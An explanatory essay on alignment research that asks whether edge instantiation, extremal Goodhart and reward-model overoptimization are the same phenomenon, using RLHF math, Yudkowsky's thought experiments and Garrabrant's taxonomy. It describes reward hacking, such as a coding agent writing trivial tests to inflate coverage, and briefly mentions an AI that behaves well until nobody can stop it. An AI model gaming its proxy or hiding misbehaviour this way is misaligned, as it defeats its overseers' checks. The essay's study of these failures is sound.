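# Edge instantiation, extremal Goodhart and reward-model overoptimization: are they the same phenomenon?

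## What are the three ideas, and what must a reader know to compare them?

Edge instantiation, extremal Goodhart and reward-model overoptimization are terms from AI research for what can go wrong when a system pursues a stated objective too hard. Edge instantiation comes from a thought experiment about very capable agents. Extremal Goodhart is a category in a classification of the ways measures fail. Reward-model overoptimization is a curve that researchers have measured on language models. Discussions of AI safety often treat the three as the same phenomenon, with the curve as laboratory evidence for the thought experiment, and the question is whether that is right.

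Edge instantiation is the hypothesis that, for most objectives anyone might write down or teach to a machine, the highest-scoring outcome is a strange extreme that nobody intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Edge instantiation*, an online encyclopedia entry on Arbital that he last edited in March 2016.

Extremal Goodhart is the claim that situations in which a measure takes an extreme value may differ greatly from the ordinary ones in which people saw it track their goal. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, whose law people usually quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Scott Garrabrant proposed the category in December 2017, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) stated it more formally.

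Reward-model overoptimization occurs when a language model, optimized against a learned model of human preferences, at first gets better and then stops improving or gets worse. Practitioners had noticed this for some time before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it carefully at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Edge instantiation is a claim about where a maximum lies, extremal Goodhart is a claim about why a measure stops working, and overoptimization is an observation about how quality changes as optimization continues. Comparing them requires a few technical concepts.

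### True goal, proxy, and selecting versus maximizing

The true goal is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy is the measurable or learned stand-in that the system optimizes. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples: people care about education but measure test scores, or care about health but count steps. When designers use a proxy, it is nearly always because measuring the true goal would take too much work. A designer may want a chatbot's answers to be accurate, but checking one answer can take a person a lot of careful work, and training requires scores for a great many answers.

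In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, each possible state s of a system has a true value G(s), which the decision-maker cannot act on directly, and a proxy value M(s), which the decision-maker can. The decision-maker picks a cutoff c and accepts only states with M(s) ≥ c. Raising c increases the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the search selects for high proxy values. At the highest c that any state meets, only the state or states that maximize M remain.

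Selecting a better option and finding the maximum depend on different things, though they can look like the same activity at different strengths. Suppose a school admits the 50 applicants with the highest test scores out of 500. The result depends on the test and on who applied, and anything rare enough in the pool will probably not turn up. Now suppose something searches for the highest score that any event in an exam room could produce. The result depends only on the proxy, which here is the test score, and on what is possible. Stealing the answer key is one way to get full marks, so the search can find it even if no applicant in a normal year has done it.

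For a language model, the pool is the base policy, which is the model before optimization. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that turns situations into actions; here it turns prompts into responses.) There are far more possible responses than any pool one could draw would contain. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments in which such models write, there are about 10^470 different sequences of 100 tokens. Almost all are gibberish that the base policy would practically never produce, but a proxy that scores text still assigns each of them a number.

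### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The proxy in the measured experiments is a reward model: a neural network, trained on preference judgments, that scores a language model's responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one for summaries of Reddit posts, and their recipe is still the standard one. They showed people a post with two summaries and asked which was better. They then took a language model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it on the answers. For a post x, a preferred summary y₁ and a rejected summary y₀, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

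loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the reward model puts the chance that people prefer y₁ at 50%. A lead of one point corresponds to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. Training widens the gap in the direction that people chose.

This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Gao and colleagues set it so that the base policy's average score is zero.

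The labels are also relative because, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, not correct or even good. People also disagree about which response is better. In the summary project, the hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A reward model therefore summarizes many somewhat noisy comparisons, all between responses that an existing model or person had written.

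### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known way to use such a score. Lambert's textbook on the method describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference judgments and train the reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This last step repeats many times, and each round starts from the model produced by the previous one. RLHF made ChatGPT possible and is now one of several training stages, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

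Developers usually limit how far the optimized model moves from its starting point, the base policy. The standard measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is based on how many times more likely the optimized model is to give a response than the base policy was. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of that ratio over many responses drawn from the optimized model, measured in nats. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response. If every response the optimized model gives is ten times as likely as it was under the base policy, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Practitioners often call it a distance, though swapping the two models generally gives a different number.

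Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this quantity from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. They wrote that the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of response and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The penalty also changes the target of training. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the known result that the ideal solution to the penalized problem is the base policy with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. As β approaches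 zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring response that the base policy could give, however unlikely it was. The objective of unpenalized reinforcement learning is therefore the maximum of the reward model, though an actual training run stops short of it after a finite number of steps.

### Best-of-n and its KL formula

Best-of-n sampling is simpler. The base policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores all of them, and the user sees only the top one. The language model itself stays exactly as it was, which is why Lambert classes best-of-n as a sampling technique, but the procedure as a whole still behaves like a new policy with its own distribution of responses. It therefore has a KL divergence from the base policy, and for this method there is a formula:

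KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can rank the base policy's possible responses by reward-model score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that a single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1) at rank u, while a single draw has density 1. The ratio in the definition of KL divergence is therefore n·u^(n−1), and its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the highest draw is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

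For n = 1,000, log n is 6.91 and the second term is 0.999, so the divergence is about 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000, log n is 11.00 and the second term is almost exactly 1, so the divergence is about 10 nats. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n curve on data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000.

On average, the highest-scoring of 1,000 draws outscores 99.9% of what the base policy would write for that prompt, and the highest-scoring of 60,000 outscores about 99.998%. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a blog post from April 2022, gives another way to interpret the divergences. If one keeps drawing until a response falls inside a chosen set, the divergence from the base policy is minus the logarithm of the set's probability under that policy. Drawing at random from the base policy's top-scoring 1 in 370 responses therefore gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats, and drawing from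 its top 1 in 22,000 gives about 10 nats.

The number of draws needed rises quickly with further optimization pressure. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 adds only about four nats, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion draws for every prompt. Even that would be far from a search of the whole space. If the reward model's highest score belongs to a response that the base policy gives once in 10^20 tries, best-of-n will in practice never find it. A policy that always gave that response would be 46 nats from the base policy.

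The formula's derivation assumes that no two draws are the same, and Beirami and colleagues proved that in general the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better output nearly every time. The true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. They also proved that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the single most likely response. For n = 1,000, this bound is negligible only if δ is far below one in two million, which is possible for long free-form answers but not for answers to yes-or-no questions.

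KL divergence also doesn't measure the direction in which a policy changes. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which adds nats without selecting for anything, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding few nats. KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, though it is reasonable within a single method.

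### Gold reward and overoptimization

To see whether optimization has gone too far, researchers have to score the true goal at many points along the way. Human judgments are too expensive for that, particularly when the differences are small, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained other reward models on this gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model against one of those reward models and scored the results with both that model and the gold model.

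The proxy reward is the score from the reward model used for optimization. The gold reward is the score from the fixed reference model, which the experiment treats as the true goal but does not use directly to select responses. Where the gold model misjudges what people want, the experiment counts the misjudgment as correct, which Gao and colleagues list as the main limitation of their setup. A fall in gold reward therefore shows that the proxy has diverged from the gold model that generated its training labels, but the experiment does not measure how far those labels differ from human intentions.

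Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy past the point where the true goal, or in these experiments the gold reward, stops improving. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model may score very well on the proxy even for prompts it has never seen, but the proxy measures the wrong thing.

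A run is overoptimized in this sense when further optimization lowers the gold reward, so a gap between the two scores is not enough. If the proxy reward rises from 0 to 2 while the gold reward rises from 0 to 1, the proxy overstates the improvement, but more optimization has so far produced better responses. If the proxy reward then rises to 3 and the gold reward falls to 0.8, the run is overoptimized, even though its responses are still better than those of the base policy.

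## What does edge instantiation claim?

Suppose a designer has an ordinary outcome X in mind and gives an agent (a system that chooses actions for their expected results) an objective on which X should score well. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that the highest-scoring solution may be a very unnatural instance of X, or not an X at all. He expects most simple corrections to fail, but doesn't think the problem is unsolvable.

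He treats edge instantiation as a special case of unforeseen maxima, and unforeseen maxima as a special case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called perverse instantiation.

### Perverse instantiation and unforeseen maxima

Bostrom discussed perverse instantiation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, by Wolf-Brenner, quotes the definition as an AI finding a way of satisfying its goal that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". An AI told to make people smile might paralyze everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. In John Danaher's summary of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the programmers then rule out direct interference with facial muscles, so the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

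Wolf-Brenner objects that "intentions" is too vague a word to use in the definition. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game astonished everyone, even its designers. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000. The designers hadn't intended the move, but they had built the program to win at Go and had no reason to object to it. If every unanticipated solution counts as perverse, so does much of what makes AI useful.

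The definition in Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* avoids this difficulty by bringing in the true goal. Call the proxy U and the true goal V. A programmer thinks through some set of policies, concludes that π₁ would score highest on U, and sees that π₁ would also be good for V. The machine searches a larger set, which contains a policy π₀ that the programmer never considered. Trouble arises when

E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁], but E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁]

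where E stands for the expected value. The overlooked policy beats the foreseen one on the proxy and is far worse on the true goal. Move 37 meets the first condition but not the second, so it is a surprise and nothing more.

Yudkowsky's example comes from the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing sensory data. A system makes such a gain when it finds a pattern that lets it describe its observations more briefly. Schmidhuber thought this would lead to science and art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would score higher by building a device that encrypts long, regular strings of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. The data look random and won't compress until the key arrives, when they become almost completely compressible, and the device can then start again.

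A mundane policy can meet the two conditions for an unforeseen maximum. For example, a courier firm that scores its drivers on parcels delivered per hour might fail to foresee that they will leave parcels at the gate. Edge instantiation adds the prediction that the overlooked policies will tend to be extremes. Yudkowsky suggests that people miss them because someone looking for ways to produce smiles automatically looks for good ways, so a plan that is both odd and worthless never comes to mind.

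### Why other variables go to extremes

The usual explanation comes from Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

The word "often" is necessary because a neglected variable with no connection to the score could end up anywhere. The system gains nothing by moving it. A neglected variable goes to an extreme when it competes with the score for something scarce, such as material, energy or time. Each gram or second taken from the variable then raises the score a little, and the objective doesn't penalize the loss, so the system keeps taking more until it reaches some outside limit.

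For example, Bill Hibbard proposed giving a superintelligent AI the goal of human happiness, which it would recognize from facial expressions, voices and body language. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes Yudkowsky's objection that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would also satisfy the goal. Later versions of the objection replace the mannequins with molecular smiley faces covering the galaxy.

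Say the objective is the number of smiling faces, and the system has 1,000 kg of material. If each face has mass m, the number of faces is

N = 1,000 kg / m

Faces of 1 kg each give a score of 1,000, faces of 1 gram give a million, and faces of 1 microgram give 10^12. Size isn't part of the objective, but maximizing the number of faces shrinks each one to the smallest object that still qualifies as a smiling face.

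Yudkowsky argues that ambiguity makes strange solutions available, but a system selects them because it is optimizing. If a system read "smiling face" loosely and picked a mass at random, evenly between one microgram and one kilogram, it would choose something under a gram about once in a thousand tries. Most of its faces would be an odd size, but a few would be about right. The maximizing system picks one microgram every time.

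Hibbard answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recognizer of human expressions that was better than any person and would not be fooled by tiny pictures. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replies that although telling two pictures apart is trivial, the system must generalize from a set of training photos to decide which new pictures count as smiles. A better recognizer does help, because it raises the minimum size of an acceptable face. But under the formula above, the system still chooses the smallest face the recognizer accepts, so the recognizer has to be right at its own boundary, where the search ends up.

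### The cauldron, and goals scored only 0 or 1

Counting smiles is an open-ended goal, but Yudkowsky's second example uses a more modest one. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, best known from Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop. In the crudest version, the objective rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. The obvious correction is to award 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so that extra water can't raise the score above 1.

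This correction doesn't work for an agent that maximizes its expected score. If the chance of success is p, the expected score is

1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

so maximizing the score means making success as close to certain as possible. Suppose that after four buckets the agent is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and will stay full. It could build helpers to keep refilling the cauldron in case one of them breaks down or someone removes water, and this would raise the probability to 99.99%. The gain is only 0.0009, but the objective contains nothing to weigh against it. Nate Soares made the same argument in a talk at Google, published as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares directed.) The broom keeps fetching water, he suggested, in case the cauldron has a leak, or in case "full" means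 slightly above the brim.

Bostrom generalized the point by arguing that a sensible agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, because its evidence about the world is uncertain. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book, applies this to an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made ten, checking again is always worth slightly more to it than stopping, so a maximum score doesn't limit how much effort it can put in.

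### An agent that settles for good enough

The next proposal is to change the agent instead of the goal. A satisficer accepts any plan that passes a threshold, such as an expected score of at least 0.999, and doesn't look for a better one. Filling the cauldron with four buckets and flooding the workshop both pass, so the agent could choose either.

The choice then depends on which plan comes up first. Yudkowsky imagines that the part of the agent that proposes plans also tries to save disk space. "Fetch water, repeat" might take less space to store than "fetch four buckets, check the level, put the bucket away, shut down". If the proposing stage ranks plans by length, it offers the flooding plan first, the plan passes the satisficing stage, and the agent carries it out. The flood happens because one stage optimizes for short plans, even though no stage maximizes water. This is why Soares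 warned that a safe top-level goal may not matter if nobody can track what the subprocesses are optimizing.

A satisficer could also pass its threshold by building a second agent that maximizes, since that may be an easy way to reach 0.999.

These arguments show that satisficing permits an extreme outcome, but not that it produces one. A proposing stage that ranked plans by how closely they resemble what people usually do would offer the four buckets first. Yudkowsky's case therefore rests on the judgment that some stage in a complicated agent will very probably rank options by a score that favors odd ones. The disk-space example makes this believable but doesn't show how common it would be.

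### The premises, and an objection about penalties

The hypothesis assumes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's capability doesn't determine its goals. A sufficiently intelligent machine would presumably understand that nobody wanted a frozen grin, and Bostrom accepts this. But he says that its goal is to make people smile, and that the programmers would have had to build in the separate goal of doing what they meant.

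Yudkowsky's other premise is that human values are complex, meaning that no short formula captures them. If they were simple, a designer could write them down in full, and the most extreme solution would also be the best one. Extreme solutions therefore do damage because the objective omits something that matters, not because they are extreme.

That leaves room for an objection. Objectives don't have to reward ever more of anything. Let w be the number of buckets of water in the cauldron, and let the score be

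−(w − 4)²

Four buckets score 0, three or five score −1, and 4,000 score about −16 million, so the maximum is inside the range, where the designer wanted it. Penalties can also move the maximum to where the designer wants it. Soares sketched what Mickey really cared about, with 1 point for a full cauldron and −10 for a flooded workshop. Under that score, a plan that raises the chance of success by 0.0009 is no longer worthwhile if it adds more than a 0.00009 chance of a flood.

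The objection is correct as far as it goes, and it means that edge instantiation can't be a theorem about all objectives. The reply is that the maximum is interior only in the variables that the objective covers. The squared formula controls the number of buckets and nothing else, so how the water gets there, and at whose expense, remains unconstrained. Even the water isn't entirely settled. When the agent is uncertain about w, its expected score works out as

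−(average of w − 4)² − (variance of w)

An agent that has brought the average to exactly four can still gain by reducing the variance, for instance by guarding the cauldron against evaporation and passers-by. The designer has stopped it from seeking an extreme quantity, but it can still seek extreme certainty about the quantity.

Removing every harmful extreme this way would require an objective that includes everything people care about, or would care about on reflection. Yudkowsky calls this full coverage. Soares leaves his list of Mickey's preferences open, ending it with "and a whole lot more".

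A reader of *Superintelligence 12* thought the demand was exaggerated and suggested asking for ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world". The reader argued that anyone able to specify a paperclip should be able to specify that as well. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* contains a partial answer, which is that a short English phrase can require a great deal of information to specify. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it describes has a very complicated shape, and the same is true of "disturbing the world".

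This is a strong reply to anyone writing an objective by hand. It is weaker when a machine has learned the phrase from many examples, because those examples may have supplied much of the missing detail. But Yudkowsky warns in *Unforeseen maximum* that a large, complicated, learned objective may also have its maximum somewhere nobody foresaw, particularly after the agent becomes more capable. A reward model is such an objective, so the hypothesis applies to it.

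### Patches and wider choices

If designers forbid a bad solution, Yudkowsky expects the search to move to the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the most similar option the ban doesn't cover. Plans similar to the forbidden one usually score well for the same reason it did.

He illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it finds that giving people heroin scores higher, so the programmers add a 100-point penalty for that. The AI then plans to give people cocaine. When the programmers penalize every known drug, it starts inventing a new one. Further bans lead it to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to advertise heroin. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the garbage and everything seems fine, until it is capable enough to alter people's brains directly.

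Yudkowsky states conditions for this story to hold. Some process must be searching for options that meet a criterion, and the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbors of a banned option. Tic-tac-toe is not rich enough, because if the center square is forbidden, anyone can check that no other square is equivalent to it. The designer must also lack an exact test of success. Chess is complicated, but a chess program can have a perfect definition of checkmate, so its makers don't have to keep patching its definition of winning. Yudkowsky cites businesses that respond to a new law with a practice just outside its wording as real-world evidence, but admits that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms.

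Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that such designs would fail, so he doubted that anyone sensible would build them. He expected that sophisticated AI systems would not pursue an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky replied that the underlying disagreement might be over whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich set of options. He thought they would, even in Christiano's preferred design, in which the agent chooses actions that its overseer would approve of. The patching story could be right about maximizers but apply to few of the systems people build.

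An unchanged objective can also start to produce bad outcomes. Arbital's *Context disaster* describes an AI that produces smiles. While it is weak, it can make people smile only by doing its job well. More intelligence or better tools give it other options, including drugs, steel fingers that stretch people's mouths, and eventually the molecular faces. If V = 0 is the value of never running the AI, the best-scoring policy has V above zero when the options are few and below zero when they are many. Yudkowsky calls this a context change. It doesn't require deception, although he also discusses an AI that deliberately behaves well until nobody can stop it.

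Context change makes the hypothesis hard to test. If weak systems are expected to look fine even when their objective is flawed, their good behavior is poor evidence about whether strong systems will be safe or dangerous, since a sound objective would produce the same behavior. A useful experiment would hold the objective fixed and vary the range of options or the strength of the search.

### Five claims that evidence could bear on

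The hypothesis contains several separate claims, and an experiment may support some of them without touching the others.

1. **The maximum is an unintended extreme.** Testing this means finding the maximum, or something close to it, and comparing its true value with that of ordinary good solutions. A decline in quality partway through a search is not enough.
2. **The pull is systematic.** Repeated searches should keep arriving at extremes, in directions that one could predict from what the objective leaves out. Errors due to ambiguity alone would scatter.
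3. **Weak search hides the problem.** One unchanged objective should give good results when the search is narrow and bad results when it is wide.
4. **The problem returns after patches.** Once designers penalize a bad solution, a wider search should find a similar one just outside the penalty. If a handful of patches held up in a rich domain, that would count against the claim.
5. **It is far worse in more capable agents.** With the objective fixed, the loss of true value should grow steeply as agents get better at searching. A loss that stayed small or leveled off would be evidence of a milder problem.

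## What is extremal Goodhart, and is it the same as edge instantiation?

In a 1975 piece on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone tries to use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) attributes the more familiar sentence about measures and targets to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* gives a banking example. If regulators require banks to hold capital reserves of 3%, under one exact definition, accountants will arrange the balance sheets to meet that definition, and the reserve figure will become a poorer guide to whether a bank is stable.

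The accountants are reacting to the rule, but a measure can also fail when nobody reacts to it. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* therefore distinguishes four mechanisms, each with an example from basketball:

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal. Height helps in basketball, but the best player was only 6′3″ (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer would probably play worse than he did.
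- Causal Goodhart: raising a proxy may do nothing for the goal if the two are correlated for some other reason. Someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball.
- Extremal Goodhart: worlds in which the proxy is extreme may be very different from the ordinary worlds in which people observed the correlation. The tallest person on record could hardly have played at all.
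- Adversarial Goodhart: optimizing a proxy gives other agents a reason to exploit it for their own ends. Players who hope to join the NBA lie about their height.

Garrabrant considers adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind the original law, and the banking example fits it. Extremal Goodhart, however, can occur without an opponent. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that none of their categories quite matches what Goodhart first discussed.

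### How an extreme value breaks a proxy

The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8′11″ (2.72 m). The pituitary disorder that made him so tall also made him unfit for basketball, because he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A scout who extended the usual trend between height and ability would have wrongly expected him to be a superb player.

The seven-footer in the regressional example is not as good as his height suggests, but a coach who knows only the players' heights should still prefer him to a man of 6′6″. For purely regressional cases, Garrabrant advises taking the option with the highest proxy value and expecting some disappointment. For extremal cases, he recommends a high value that is still within the familiar range. A coach who picks Wadlow would have done better with the less extreme seven-footer.

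Garrabrant offers two reasons to expect such failures. First, patterns tend to fail on groups of cases that are simple to describe, and "all the worlds where the proxy is very large" is one such group. Second, extreme proxy values are rare among ordinary observations, so they can coincide with terrible outcomes and barely affect the correlation between the proxy and the goal.

His earlier post, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, illustrates the statistical point with an example. Let the proxy be a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and let the goal be the remainder when that number is divided by 1,000. The goal equals the proxy everywhere except at 1,000, where it is 0. Over all 1,001 numbers, the correlation is 0.994. Someone who checks the proxy on 50 random numbers has a 95% chance of finding a perfect match. But a search for the highest proxy value returns 1,000, which has the lowest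 possible goal value.

Abram Demski and Garrabrant, in MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, relate this to the difference between interpolating within the range of past data, which is fairly safe, and extrapolating beyond it, which is not. They find the extremal type particularly worrying because weak optimization may give no sign of trouble. As optimization gets stronger, they expect regressional problems to appear first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones, roughly in that order.

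Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two kinds. In the kind they call model insufficiency, a single relationship holds everywhere, but people have adopted a simplified version of it that is accurate only where they looked. Suppose the true goal depends on some quantity x as

G = x − x²/100

and nobody has seen x go above 5. In that range the squared term never removes more than 5% of x, so people reasonably adopt x itself as the proxy. At x = 50 the goal reaches its peak of 25. At x = 100 the proxy has doubled again and the goal is back to zero.

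In the other kind, a change in regime, the relationship itself is different in the extreme region. Their example is wind. Instruments may read too low in winds stronger than they can tolerate, which changes the link between measured speed and damage. The relation between wind speed and height also changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, so someone could learn the correct relation for low altitudes and still be wrong higher up.

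More data from the ordinary range can help with model insufficiency, because the squared term is present there, though small, but it can't reveal a change in regime that has no effect in that range.

### Doubts about the category

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, objects that the taxonomy defines some types statistically and the adversarial type in terms of agents, which makes it hard to show that the types don't overlap or that they cover every case. The reply also suggests splitting the adversarial type into subtypes, including "unforeseen maxima", the class to which edge instantiation belongs. Edge instantiation would then be adversarial, though others would call it extremal. The reply calls this suggestion half-baked, but it shows that the boundaries between the types are unsettled.

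Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* sorts the failures by what the decision-maker got wrong about cause and effect. It treats extremal Goodhart as a special case of functional error, which means knowing which things affect the goal but being wrong about how. In one of his examples, biologists expected an animal's resting energy use to grow with the 2/3 power of its mass, but Max Kleiber's observations fitted the 3/4 power. For an animal 1,000 times heavier, the first rule predicts 100 times the energy use and the second about 178 times. The error is present at every size, and it becomes large when someone extrapolates a long way. This description fits model insufficiency very well, because in that case the extreme value exposes a mistake that already existed.

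Another line of work classifies outcomes rather than causes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy and examine what happens among the highest-scoring options. They call the result weak Goodhart when further optimization is useless for the goal and strong Goodhart when it does harm. In their model, the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case, in which the proxy becomes less and less informative but the goal still reaches its maximum. They describe Manheim and Garrabrant's distinctions as useful but not a full formalization of the problem.

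If the true goal rises and then falls as the proxy increases, that is compatible with extremal Goodhart but doesn't establish that the search has entered a region where the old relationship no longer holds. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* shows that selection can first raise the average goal value and then return it to its starting level, even when the error is independent of the goal and follows the same distribution everywhere. This happens when very large errors are common enough compared with very large goal values. The post classes the effect as regressional Goodhart.

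Some recent writers have changed the definition of extremal Goodhart to depend on the effect of optimization instead of the cause of the failure. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls a failure extremal when, past some threshold, more optimization of the proxy makes the true outcome worse. Its example is a coding agent told to maximize test coverage (the share of a program's lines that the tests run), which writes trivial tests that run the lines without checking the logic. On this definition, overoptimization is extremal Goodhart whenever the true outcome starts to get worse, and no experiment could show otherwise. Garrabrant's definition specifies a cause, so evidence can show whether it applies in a given case.

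### Goal and proxy inside a circle

In his main mathematical example, Garrabrant takes a correlated goal and proxy with a joint normal distribution, a bell curve in two dimensions, and removes every state too far from the center. He gives no figures, but they are easy to supply.

Let the goal V and the proxy U each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the cut, with a correlation of 0.8. Allow only states inside a circle of radius 5:

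U² + V² ≤ 25

Without the circle, states with proxy value u have an average goal value of 0.8u, which is 2.4 at u = 3 and 3.6 at u = 4.5. The average goal value is lower than the proxy value, as expected under regressional Goodhart, but it keeps rising as the proxy rises. Yudkowsky notes in *Goodhart's Curse* that picking the highest proxy value is the best available strategy in this case.

With the circle in place, the trend line V = 0.8U meets the boundary at a proxy of 3.9 and a goal of 3.1. Beyond that point, the states on the trend line are impossible. A state with a proxy of 4.5 can have a goal of at most √(25 − 20.25), or about 2.2. At a proxy of 5, the only possible state has a goal of 0.

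How much searching does it take to get there? For proxy value t, the goal in the uncut distribution varies around 0.8t with a standard deviation of 0.6. The chance that one draw has a proxy of at least u and also lies inside the circle is therefore very nearly

P(u) = ∫ φ(t) · Φ( (√(25 − t²) − 0.8t) / 0.6 ) dt, for t from u to 5

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The cut removes so few states in total that rescaling makes almost no difference. Working this out numerically gives the following table, in which n is one divided by that chance and the divergence comes from the best-of-n formula.

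| Proxy value | Draws that reach it | Divergence at that n | Average goal there | Highest possible goal there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 in 800 | 5.7 nats | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 3.65 | 1 in 14,000 | 8.6 nats | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 4.0 | 1 in 180,000 | 11 nats | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 4.5 | 1 in 130 million | 18 nats | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 4.9 | 1 in 45 trillion | 30 nats | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5.0 | none | no finite value | 0 | 0 |

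The average goal peaks at 2.7 when the proxy is about 3.65, slightly before the trend line reaches the boundary, because the circle has already begun to cut off the best states. After that, the goal declines slowly as the number of samples grows. A best-of-60,000 search would typically end near a proxy of 3.9, with a goal of about 2.6, and getting close to the extreme takes tens of trillions of draws.

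The correlation is the main reason for this. States with a very high proxy would usually have a high goal too, and the circle excludes those states. At a proxy of 4.5, it keeps fewer than 1% of the states in the uncut distribution. If the goal and the proxy were uncorrelated, about one draw in ten million would reach a proxy of 4.9, over four million times as many as with the correlation. A better proxy therefore makes a sampler much less likely to reach the bad extreme, but it doesn't protect a true maximizer. Whatever the correlation, a procedure that solves directly for the highest proxy value in the circle returns the point with proxy 5 and goal 0.

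Both terms apply to this point. It is an example of extremal Goodhart because the correlation that held in ordinary states no longer matters, and of edge instantiation because the maximum lies at an unintended edge. Garrabrant writes that once the search is strong enough, the boundary of what is possible determines the result, an explanation that would fit either term.

This example is milder than Yudkowsky's. An unselected draw has an average goal value of 0, so even the most extreme search does no worse than not searching. *Constructing Goodhart* says it is surprisingly hard to build a simple model in which optimizing something almost right does worse than not optimizing. In the whole-number example, optimizing does worse because the goal was defined that way, with an average value of 499 while the search returns 0. In the smiling-faces example, it does worse because the faces use up material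 that people need.

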